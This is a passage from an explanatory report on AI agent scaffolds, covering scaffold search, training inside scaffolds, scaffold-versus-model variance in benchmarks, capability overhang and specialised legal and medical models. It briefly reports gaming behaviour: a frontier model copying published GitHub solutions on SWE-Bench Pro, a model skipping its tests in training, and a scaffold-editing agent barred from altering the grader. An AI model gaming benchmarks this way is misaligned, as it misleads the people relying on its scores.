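One task is worth 1.1 points, so the middleware's gain and the prompt's loss are each about two tasks and could be chance. The result also doesn't show that instructions are useless. The prompt contained 79 lines of general guidance on how to work, much of which relied on the other new parts. By contrast, OpenAI's page-checking prompt on GDPval, which accompanied a gain, relied only on things GPT-5 could already do.

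Parts of a scaffold can also interfere with each other. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with memory alone and 53.3% with the full scaffold. Lin and colleagues found that several parts pushed the agent towards the same final checks, which used up its turns.

A part of a scaffold that helps one model can be unnecessary for the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. Anthropic dropped its context resets once Opus 4.5 had largely stopped finishing early. With Opus 4.6, it no longer had to divide the work of building an app into separate stages. It kept the planner because the agent built less ambitious apps without one. The judge still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability, but was a needless expense on easier jobs.

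### Searching for a better scaffold automatically

Engineers usually improve scaffolds by reading records of failed runs and changing whatever seems to have caused the failure. Lin and colleagues automated this process to produce their improved scaffold. GPT-5.4 attempted every task at least twice. A second agent looked for the causes of failure, and a third edited the scaffold's files, predicting which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system reversed edits that hadn't worked. The editing agent couldn't change the grader, switch models or raise the reasoning budget, since these would have been easy ways to raise the score.

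Ten rounds took about 32 hours. The resulting scaffold scored higher than Codex, which scored 71.9% with the same model. The editing agent predicted 51% of the tasks that its changes fixed, compared with 11% for random guessing. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that its changes broke, compared with 5% for random guessing.

The 7.3-point gain is probably an overestimate, because Lin and colleagues chose the best round using the same 89 tasks on which they report the score. On SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that involve fixing real software faults, the new scaffold scored 75.6% and the basic one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks, though the new one used 12% fewer tokens. On the original 89 tasks, it also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. So the improvements carried over well to other models, but there is much weaker evidence that they carry over to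 other work.

*ReCreate* guards against this problem by developing a scaffold on one set of tasks and testing it on another. Its editing agent also collects proposed changes from many runs and keeps only those that seem to apply across the whole field. One made agents inspect their code changes before submitting, because they often submitted an empty file by mistake. Hao and colleagues report that this check alone raised the pass rate by more than 2%. They also argue that reading the runs is cheaper than searching by score alone. With one earlier system that searched by score, designing a single agent using 20 sample tasks cost about $500.

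The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists several other systems of this kind, including AutoHarness and Meta-Harness. They all need a way to tell whether a change helped. For code, a test suite can do this in minutes. A bank would need a large set of past loan reviews and a reliable way to grade new memos on them.

### Training the model inside its scaffold

A scaffold can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If those attempts take place inside a scaffold, the model learns to use that scaffold's tools and respond to its error messages.

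One common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward r gets the weight (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A scaffold that makes tasks too easy can therefore slow training.

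Older training systems often needed their own version of the loop. *Polar* (2026) instead records the calls between an unmodified scaffold and the model, and trains on those. Li and colleagues report that its gains for a single model ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own scaffold, to 22.6 points in Codex. The gain in Qwen Code was probably small because the model had already learned most of what it needed for that scaffold. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also trains inside the scaffold that users will run. It raised a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified with about 6,000 training examples.

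In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) changed the model and the scaffold together. While a small model trained on software repairs, one larger model wrote hints for it and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved its tools. For example, when the small model began to skip its tests late in training, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the tool for preparing a repair so that it ran them automatically. The average score on three repair benchmarks reached 44.9%, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training in a fixed scaffold. Part of this gain reflects the engineering skill of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much stronger than the small model.

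Only some of the help had a lasting effect on the model. Tang and colleagues removed all the hints before testing and found that those explaining why a repair works had produced a lasting improvement. Hints that nearly gave the answer left the model worse than ordinary training did, apparently because it had skipped the steps it needed to practise. The new tools remained necessary, and removing them lowered scores by up to 7.7 points.

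This kind of training doesn't always help much. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an older 8-billion-parameter model on attempts from four scaffolds. Its average score in those scaffolds rose by less than one point, and it did not improve significantly in a fifth scaffold it had not seen. The model solved only about 6% of the tasks and learned mostly from a fixed set of old attempts, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. Training in a single simple scaffold may also leave a model brittle. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when their tools changed. The makers of Kimi K3, by contrast, varied the scaffold during training.

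The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider move to train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into models. This makes it harder to say whether the model or the scaffold is holding an agent back, since a released model may already have learned from the scaffold it will run in. Companies' secrecy about training makes it harder still. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published how it trains models for Codex, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's success in Codex comes from practice with Codex's own tools.

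## How much of the result comes from the scaffold and how much from the model?

In 2026, several research groups ran the same models in different scaffolds to find out whether the scaffold or the model affects scores more. One group found that scores varied about eight times as much between scaffolds as between models. Others found that the scaffold hardly mattered. Most of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each group chose to compare.

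### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues make the boldest case for the scaffold in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026). They argue that on long tasks, when comparing frontier models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score as much as the model does, or more. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

The thesis compares two variances. Let B(M, H) be the benchmark score of model M in scaffold H (for "harness"):

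HV(M) = Var_H[B(M, H)]

MV(H) = Var_M[B(M, H)]

Scaffold variance (HV) measures how much one model's score changes across scaffolds. Model variance (MV) measures how much scores differ between models using the same scaffold. The thesis is that HV is often about as large as MV or larger.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 code-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the agent's entire history in the context and passed on raw error messages. The improved one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each model attempted every task twice in each scaffold. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

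| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| **Scaffold variance** | 12.17 | 29.56 | 13.72 | |

GPT-5.4's average score is 59.0, and its three scores differ from this by −4.0, −0.5 and +4.5 points, which gives a variance of 12.17. The three scaffold variances average 18.48, which is 7.8 times the 2.37 average of the three model variances.

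The ratio of 7.8 compares squared effects, which makes the difference look larger. In percentage points, the scaffold effect is about 2.8 times the model effect (the square root of 7.8). Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one scaffold were 2.5 to 5 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result with control theory. They argue that a better model can't make up for missing feedback, because the model depends on the scaffold for all its feedback. But even a very simple scaffold returns the output of each command, so a strong model can run its own tests and read the results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of 642 coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold with about 100 lines of code.

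### Why the ratio came out so high

Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). This fits the thesis, which is only about comparable models, but it also made the model variance small before the experiment began. If they had added a fourth model that scored 10 points below the average of the others in every scaffold, the average model variance would have risen from 2.4 to about 20, and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.9.

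Much of the original ratio of 7.8 also came from including the minimal scaffold, which never retried a failed tool call and let the agent submit an empty repair. Few companies would deploy an agent like that. Without this scaffold, the same formula gives a ratio of 3.3, or 4.5 after correcting for having only two scaffolds left, which is still a large scaffold effect.

The ranking of the models is also less certain than it looks. In six of the nine comparisons that Zhang and colleagues count, switching between two scaffolds reversed the order of two models. Three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. Scores from repeat runs never differed by more than one point, but a different set of 100 tasks could easily change gaps this small.

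By SWE-bench's labels, 91 of the 100 tasks take a programmer an hour or less. A thesis about long tasks would be better tested on projects like those in the Remote Labor Index.

Zhang and colleagues also cite public leaderboards, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread between the six leading models in the standard scaffold. But Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. They also found that one frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks when they blocked GitHub. If two scaffolds give a model different access to the web, a higher score may partly reflect more copying.

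### Studies in which the model mattered more

Sun and colleagues found the opposite on Agents' Last Exam, their test of long professional projects. In one scaffold, OpenClaw, overall pass rates ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a difference of 16.8 points. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5.5's pass rate by at most 4.9 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by at most 7.2. They concluded that the choice of model accounts for roughly three times as much of the spread in pass rates as the choice of scaffold.

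This comparison favours the model, because it covers many more models than scaffolds and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with sample size. Sun and colleagues' results table lists 14 models (they write of 12), but only five scaffolds for GPT-5.5 and three for Opus 4.7. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow in this way, so the table below gives it alongside the gap, both calculated from their pass rates.

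| What changes | What stays the same | Number compared | Best minus worst | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenClaw | 14 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| Model (top five only) | OpenClaw | 5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 13.3 | 6.8 |

Switching between the five best models changes the result about as much as changing Opus 4.7's scaffold. With 152 tasks, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

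Sun and colleagues left GPT-5.4 out of their comparison, although it shows the largest scaffold effect in their results. It passed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex, 11.8% in the team's own scaffold and 20.5% in OpenClaw. It worked for about 52 hours in total in Codex and 174 hours in OpenClaw, which suggests that its Codex score may be low because it often stopped too early.

The coding results from Dan and colleagues show more clearly that the model matters more than the scaffold. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 repaired tasks. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Another 65.0% was variation between runs that none of these factors explained.

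The model and scaffold shares look tiny because they are shares of the variance in single pass-or-fail results, which depend mostly on the task and on luck. Comparing the two shares is more informative, and the model's is about nine times the scaffold's. The formulas from the Binding Constraint Thesis give a ratio of about 0.2 on the same scores, compared with 7.8 in the original experiment.

Most of this result comes from one weaker model, Inkling, which solved 84.1% to 91.6% of the tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 96% and 98% in nearly every scaffold, so their scores could hardly vary by model or scaffold. Without Inkling, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use than on the share of tasks solved. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the scaffold Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

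Lau and colleagues ran two models on their investment banking tasks, which are closer to office work, in three general-purpose scaffolds (OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose). Across the scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6's average score varied by only 0.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. Running time varied much more, with GPT-5.2 taking about 30 minutes per task in OpenHands and 16 in OpenCode. A bank would therefore gain little quality by switching between these scaffolds. But the two models' scores were also within four points of each other, and none of the scaffolds was built for banking.

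*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between model and scaffold. In more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks, the models' estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. A large gap was likely because the three models included GPT-4o, from 2024, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the only two scaffolds were both simple loops.

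Another of their experiments is better evidence that scaffolding has limits. They gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. For procedural work, such as building a model to predict material properties, one or two correct steps improved results. For work that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

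### How the sample decides the answer

The best data for comparing the two effects come from *Harness-Bench*, by Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026). They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks modelled on everyday digital work, such as cleaning sales data or collecting documents from a group of people. An agent earns partial credit for each part of a task it finishes. Because every model ran in every scaffold, readers can leave out some models or scaffolds and see how the comparison changes.

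The table does this with the two variances from the Binding Constraint Thesis. The ratios use unrounded figures.

| Included | Scaffold variance | Model variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models and all seven scaffolds | 25.8 | 47.2 | 0.5 |
| Eight models, without the two small ones that ran locally | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| The same eight models, without the weakest scaffold | 2.7 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
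| Three nearly equal models and all seven scaffolds | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 |

The three nearly equal models are GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, whose average scores are within 0.2 points of each other. The scaffold seems to matter about four times as much as the model when only these three are included, but half as much as the model when all ten are, even though the agents and tasks haven't changed. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance contributes to all these variances, but it can't explain such a large change.

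Which models to compare depends on what the comparison is for. A bank that wants an agent this month will probably choose among a few leading models with similar scores, so it could gain as much from testing a second scaffold as from testing a second model. Someone who wants to know why agents improved so much in a year has to compare models whose scores are far apart, and the model will usually explain more of the improvement than the scaffold.

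Testing whether scaffolding is what still holds models back would also require comparing today's scaffolds with the best one anybody could build. These experiments only compare existing scaffolds with each other, so they can't reveal a weakness that all of them might share.

### When a scaffold makes a large difference

The largest scaffold effects tend to appear when a model lacks a tool it needs or can't use the tools it has. In Harness-Bench, the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose. Yao and colleagues traced failures in paired runs to poor tool choices and to agents that regained access to their tools but didn't proceed with the work. For each of the other nine models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 5.0 to 9.5 points.

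In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of GAIA's harder questions correctly in a simple loop called ReAct and 84% in a more structured scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. GAIA questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. Starace also tested another structured scaffold, with a planner and an executor.

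These figures leave out runs that failed because of a bug in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong answers shrinks the gap to 14 points, because the bug mostly affected the structured scaffolds. Excluding the failed runs is reasonable, since the bug was unrelated to how well the scaffolds worked. But it occurred when agents fetched web pages, so the remaining runs may not be a fair sample of the questions.

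The scaffolds also differed in their tools, with ReAct having a full web browser and the structured scaffolds having a search tool and a text editor. Both structured scaffolds gave Opus nearly the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so much of the gap may come from the tools they shared. For an employer, a gain from tools is still a benefit of the scaffold, but adding a search tool would be cheaper than building a team of cooperating agents.

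A scaffold can also help one model and harm another. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 tasks that involved analysing scientific data. These are their scores out of 100.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Claude Code's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
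| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | +14.1 |
| **Average** | 37.2 | 37.1 | −0.1 |

The two scaffolds are equally good on average, but the choice between them changed every model's score by at least 5 points. Some models did better with one and some with the other, so reporting only the average would hide the scaffold's effect. Anthropic and OpenAI built these scaffolds for their own models, and none of the four models tested comes from either company, so poor fit between model and scaffold may be more common here than in an ordinary deployment.

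Matching scaffolds to models helps modestly once obvious mismatches are avoided. Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged. Paying more didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly three times as much to run in Nanobot as in OpenClaw but earned full credit less often.

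### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

On routine code repair, a larger scaffold helped a newer model less than its predecessor. Hu and colleagues compared results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that moving from mini-SWE-agent to the larger scaffold OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

Hu and colleagues' own experiments on 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro were less clear. With Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points (18 tasks) for the weakest model to 2.7 points (eight tasks) for the strongest, which is weak evidence by itself. With DeepSeek models, OpenCode added little for the old R1, more for the models that followed, and only 0.6 points for V4-Pro. They suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complicated scaffold, or strong enough to manage without one.

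More open-ended programming work showed the opposite trend. Only the stronger models benefited consistently from OpenCode on both ProgramBench, which tests rebuilding programs, and GitTaskBench, a set of varied tasks that draw on existing code. On the full ProgramBench, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 7.3.

Hu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models heavily on code repair, so a model may have already learned the routine that a scaffold would otherwise supply. Many office projects are more like the open-ended tasks, because the agent has to decide which steps to take. If that similarity holds, better models could make good scaffolds more valuable in offices for a while. But the study turned off extended reasoning for every model, and models that plan at length before acting may need less help from a scaffold.

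GAIA shows a similar split between easy and hard work. On the easier questions, Starace found that the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points. These figures also leave out the runs that hit the bug.

The scaffold's effect shrinks as a test becomes easy, partly because scores have less room to rise. An agent that already scores 97% can gain at most 3 percentage points from a better scaffold. The effect can return when the same model attempts something harder.

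The scaffold's measured effect also depends on how a test counts success. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds (the rank correlation between score and variation was −0.76). But the share of tasks with full credit still varied by 9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on average, and by 13.5 for GLM-5.3. Chance probably accounts for several of those points, because each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task only once. Still, an agent can lose full credit through one small slip, so the scaffold's checks may matter most to an employer who needs finished work.

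Even the newest models can gain a lot from a setup that suits them. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, so Astra is ahead only when it uses the adapted setup. But better models have raised scores more than the adapted setup has. Frontier models scored under 1% when the test launched in March, and better models have since added about 70 points or more in the standard setup, compared with the 30 points the adapted setup added for Astra.

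### The capability overhang debate

People who believe in a large capability overhang can point to some big gains from better scaffolds. Starace reports that Pimpale and colleagues (2025) found Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Anyone who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

But such a gain shows only that the first setup was poor, not how much more the model could do in a good one. The differences between good scaffolds are usually much smaller. Sceptics such as Patel can also point out that people keep discovering what an older model could have done only after a better model does it.

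The best test would put a model from a year ago into today's best scaffold. If it matched today's scores, the ability was there all along and people lacked the means to use it. The share of a year's progress that the scaffold explains would be

(old model in new scaffold − old model in old scaffold) / (new model in new scaffold − old model in old scaffold)

Suppose last year's agent scored 20% and this year's agent scored 60%. If last year's model scores 50% in this year's scaffold, the scaffold explains three quarters of the 40-point gain. If the old model scores 25%, the scaffold explains one eighth.

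A fourth measurement, of the new model in the old scaffold, is needed too, because the two changes can depend on each other. The SWE-bench Verified results that Hu and colleagues collected show why:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% |

From the weakest combination to the strongest, the score rises by 17.6 points. The scaffold adds 13.6 of those points (77%) if it changes first, but only 5.5 (31%) if the model changes first. Both calculations are correct. The older model in the bigger scaffold also slightly beats the newer model in the small one, so on this test a good scaffold raised the score about as much as one model generation did. But the two models came out only three months apart, and both scaffolds were available at the same time, so this comparison doesn't measure a year's progress.

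Agents' Last Exam also supports the idea of a short-term overhang. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 20.4% of the tasks when running in Cursor, a commercial coding agent. In Claude Code, the newer Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8%, and the even newer Fable 5 passed 22.0%. A team that already had Opus 4.7 could have gained more by switching to Cursor than by waiting to use Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

Over a longer period, however, results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the model matters more than the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, now about a year old, completed 3.75% of the freelance projects, even after the researchers had added software and time. The newer Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% in July 2026, with a much better setup that included a second agent as critic. Opus 4.5 would probably have completed no more than that with the same setup. Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%, so by this estimate the July setup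 explains at most about 12% of the rise from 3.75%. The share could be larger if Anthropic's scaffold for Fable 5.2 was much better than the July one.

Running the year-old model directly would be more convincing, but the details could easily bias the result. Today's scaffolds suit today's models, so the researchers would have to adapt the tools and instructions for the old model before counting a low score as a failure. They would also have to keep newer models out of the scaffold. If Fable 5.2 acted as the critic for Opus 4.5, a better result might come from Fable 5.2's judgement. The models being compared would need the same budget, and the tasks would have to be new, because a scaffold tuned on a benchmark may contain hints about its answers.

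SWE-Bench Pro V2 would be an easy place to start, because its tasks are public and both mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code run on it. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in Claude Code. If Opus 4.5 came close to that in the current version of Claude Code, most of the year's apparent progress on these tasks would be overhang, meaning ability the older model already had. Office work would need a similar test on something like BankerToolBench, where the best scaffold for a year-old model might be quite different.

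The rest of what OpenAI means by overhang is the value people miss because they never give a capable model the work, and no benchmark score can measure that.

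## What does specialising a model or agent for a profession add?

Specialised AI systems tend to cite better sources than general ones, and some cost far less to run, but they aren't reliably more accurate. In one blind test, doctors preferred a medical tool to three frontier models, but in another test, two well-known legal products did worse than a standard search method.

### Ways to specialise

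If the bank wants better credit memos from its agent, it can train the model further on texts, train it on tasks, or leave the model unchanged and improve what it works with.

Further training on texts continues the process that produced the model. Developers train it on old memos, lending manuals and rulings on defaults, adjusting it to predict each next word better. The model learns vocabulary, facts and how documents are usually structured. It may also get worse at other things, which researchers call forgetting, so developers often mix in general text.

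With reinforcement learning, the model would practise loan reviews and learn from a grader's scores, perhaps inside the scaffold that customers will use. Each practice task needs files, tools and a grader, so it costs much more to prepare than a text.

The bank can instead leave the model unchanged and specialise the scaffold. Hao and colleagues divide a scaffold for a particular field into four parts: a role with background knowledge, a procedure with checks, a set of tools, and a memory. Many professional products also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's context. When a lending rule changes, the bank only has to edit a document. But someone who knows the work has to write the procedure down, which Hao and colleagues note is laborious and hard to repeat for many fields.

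Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, has published unusually detailed costs for retraining a model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Qwen3.5-397B, a model with freely available weights, on texts and tasks for law, tax and journalism. The final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in computing. The whole effort, including staff, experts and experiments, cost about $40 million. Most of that went on research and engineering that the company can reuse, so its next model should be cheaper.

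### The early specialised models

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive way to specialise it, and Bloomberg did this in 2023 with its financial model, BloombergGPT. According to The Decoder's *BloombergGPT is a GPT-3 level language model for the financial industry*, the company assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) tested OpenAI's models on eight financial datasets and found that GPT-4, a general model, matched or beat finance models on many of them with little or no adaptation.

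*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a similar result in medicine, where a method called Medprompt matched or beat specialised medical training without changing the model. For each exam question, Medprompt showed a general model solved examples of similar questions and had it write out its reasoning. It then repeated the question with the answer options in a different order and combined the results.

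These comparisons don't isolate the effect of specialisation, because the general models were often newer and larger. The same problem affects *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal work. General frontier models beat most legal models in it, probably because most of the legal models were older. But one small legal model, LegalOne-8B, scored 65.1% and beat several general ones. A fairer test compares a specialised model with the model it started from.

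### Law

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products with ChatGPT on 200 questions from US law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources, probably because they search legal databases while ChatGPT searched the open web.

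A group of practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, while the AI products scored 74% to 78%. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly because their answers were shorter and left out points in the reference answers. The lawyers still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question.

Vals AI doesn't sell any of the four products, but at least one of the companies that make them is a Vals AI customer. Vals AI also let companies withdraw before publication, which could have removed some of the weaker products.

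Two products from larger publishers did badly in a Stanford test of statutory surveys, which compare the law across many jurisdictions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, 2026) used a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent months compiling. Westlaw's AI tool answered 58% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64%, while a standard RAG system had scored 70% in earlier work. Guessing would score 50% if the answers were evenly split between yes and no. Access to a good legal database doesn't guarantee that a product will find the right statute or read its exceptions correctly.

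Thomson Reuters' own results are the most useful for measuring what training adds, because they include the model before that training. Chen and colleagues ran every model in the same scaffold. The table gives average scores in percent and lists two individual tests separately. GLM-5.2 is a general model with open weights, released in June 2026.

| | Qwen3.5-397B (starting model) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
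|---|---|---|---|---|
| All legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Legal agent tasks only | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| All tax tests | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| All general tests | 73.5 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Coding only | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

Training added 5.1 points in law and 15.1 points on multi-step legal tasks for agents. But GLM-5.2 scored almost as well in law without further training. The seller also chose and ran these tests, so the results may overstate how well Thomson performs.

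### Medicine

A stronger result favours specialised medical tools. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising doctors compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. The 620 questions were ones that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians.

The study's main measure is the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points on accuracy, compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on source quality, at +38.8. Its documents may explain that lead, but the study tested the finished product, so the results can't separate the effects of documents, instructions and training.

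OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. But none of the researchers works for the company, and they set their analysis plan in advance. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers. On questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, its accuracy lead was smaller, at 14.1 points.

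Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, it won on accuracy about as often as it lost.

Feng and colleagues also discuss a study with the opposite result, in which general tools outperformed specialised ones, including OpenEvidence. In that study, 12 doctors from one institution graded answers to questions that doctors had asked the institution's ChatGPT system. In both studies, the kind of tool that doctors had originally asked performed better. People may learn what a tool is good at and ask it questions that suit it, so a hospital should test products on questions its own staff ask.

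The evidence for medically trained models is weaker. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, but the top four models were all general. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma 27B often came second, but the other medical models failed to beat several general ones. The paper notes that the models also differed in age, design and scale of training, so these results don't show that medical training is useless.

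### The same work for less money

A small specialised model can be worth using even if it doesn't beat the best general model. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma 4B cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the paper's comparison. Medical training made the MedGemma models only slightly worse on general tests than ordinary models of the same size. On medical images, MedGemma beat much larger general models.

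Sun and colleagues ran three models on Agents' Last Exam in the same scaffold, Cursor. Cursor's maker had specialised one of them, Composer 2.5, for coding. The costs and times below are totals across the three difficulty tiers, which overlap slightly.

| Model in Cursor | Full-pass rate | Total cost | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 20.4% | $87 | 260 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | $180 | 91 hours |
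| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.4% | $2,012 | 78 hours |

Composer passed about as many tasks as GPT-5.5 at half the cost, but took nearly three times as long. It cost about one twenty-third as much as Opus 4.7. These costs are the prices companies charge, which may differ from what they spend on computing.

Composer's saving over GPT-5.5 matters little if people have to check the work. If someone paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each of the 152 results, the checking costs $1,520, while choosing Composer saves $93. The saving over Opus 4.7 is large enough to matter even with that checking.

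### Would enough task data automate office work?

In May 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued to Patel that specialisation could eventually cover nearly all office work. Bricken expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, even if AI research stalled and developers had to teach the model every task individually. Douglas thinks current methods need only the right data, and he argued that collecting it costs very little compared with the salaries for the work.

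Douglas imagined the data as a mixture of recordings of people's screens and practice tasks with a clear result. The recordings would show a model how the work is done, and the tasks, such as building a website that works and that people like, would teach it to do the work well. He added that long tasks can be easier to judge than short ones, because it is easy to see whether a business made money.

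Patel then asked whether longer tasks would slow progress, since a model needs more computing before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Bricken replied that models, like people, could practise the hard parts separately. Douglas accepted that some feedback can't be hurried, since cells, for example, take time to grow. A bank may also wait years to find out whether the bakery loan was a good idea, and by then interest rates and the bakery trade may have changed.

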